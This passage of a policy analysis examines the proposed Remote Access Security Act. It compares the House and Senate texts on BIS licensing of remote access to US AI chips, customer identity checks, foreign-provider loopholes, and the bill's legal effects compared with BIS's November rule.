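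CNAS regards those identity checks as essential, because a provider cannot refuse a prohibited customer without knowing who the customer is. It replies to critics who fear surveillance that providers would report customers' identities, not the contents of their work, and compares the duty to the one banks already have. That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because banks also report suspicious transactions. Still, checking who is renting a thousand chips is much less intrusive than checking what they are computing. Neither text requires identity checks, but BIS could demand the information once it had authority over remote access.

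BIS could reduce the burden by setting a high threshold, as it did in November. Without one, applications that take about two months on average would delay rentals that can otherwise start within minutes. Latham & Watkins advises companies to plan for losing access to cloud resources while an application is pending.

Another objection is that customers would leave American cloud companies for foreign ones. RASA would let BIS partly address this, because both texts cover items under US jurisdiction wherever they are. BIS could write a rule that applied the same licence requirement to a Japanese provider using Nvidia chips as to an American provider. But the Japanese provider would be harder to inspect, and BIS would have no power over a Chinese provider using chips that were entirely outside US jurisdiction.

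Customers that BIS does not intend to restrict might also leave. Under the House text, a Canadian bank's lawyers could not rule out that Washington might one day cut off its computing. ITI fears that badly drawn rules would push other countries towards Chinese technology. The Senate text would raise less concern, because its definition generally excludes a Canadian bank with no Chinese parent.

### What the bill would add to the November rule

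The November rule deals with "data centers in third countries", according to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, so RASA's clearest addition is power over chips in the United States. The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that these chips account for about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American chips.

The bill would also give controls on foreign data centres a firmer legal basis, because BIS could regulate the access itself instead of relying on its contested in-country transfer theory. Access continues for as long as the customer keeps logging in, so BIS could require a licence even for a rental that Eastlake already had in Kuala Lumpur. BIS still could not punish the operator for access provided before the requirement took effect, because neither text authorises retroactive penalties.

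However, the Senate text could create a new legal problem for BIS. A challenger could argue that Congress had limited BIS's control of remote use to four countries, infrastructure services and ten years. BIS could not then go further by describing access by a new platform customer, or by a Sudanese customer, as an in-country transfer. BIS would answer that RASA adds to its powers without removing any, which seems the better reading. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that the bill leaves BIS's existing powers unchanged, but neither version does so.

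Supporters also want a power that outlasts the current administration. BIS can revise or repeal the November rule, as it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, whereas only Congress can repeal a statute. But RASA would not require BIS to keep or issue any restrictions. A future administration could repeal the November rule, issue no rules under RASA, and leave Eastlake free to rent chips in both Malaysia and Virginia. Representative Gabe Amo therefore overstated the bill's effect when he told the House that it "demands that the administration act", and FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) also overstates it by writing as if adversaries would lose access once the bill passed.
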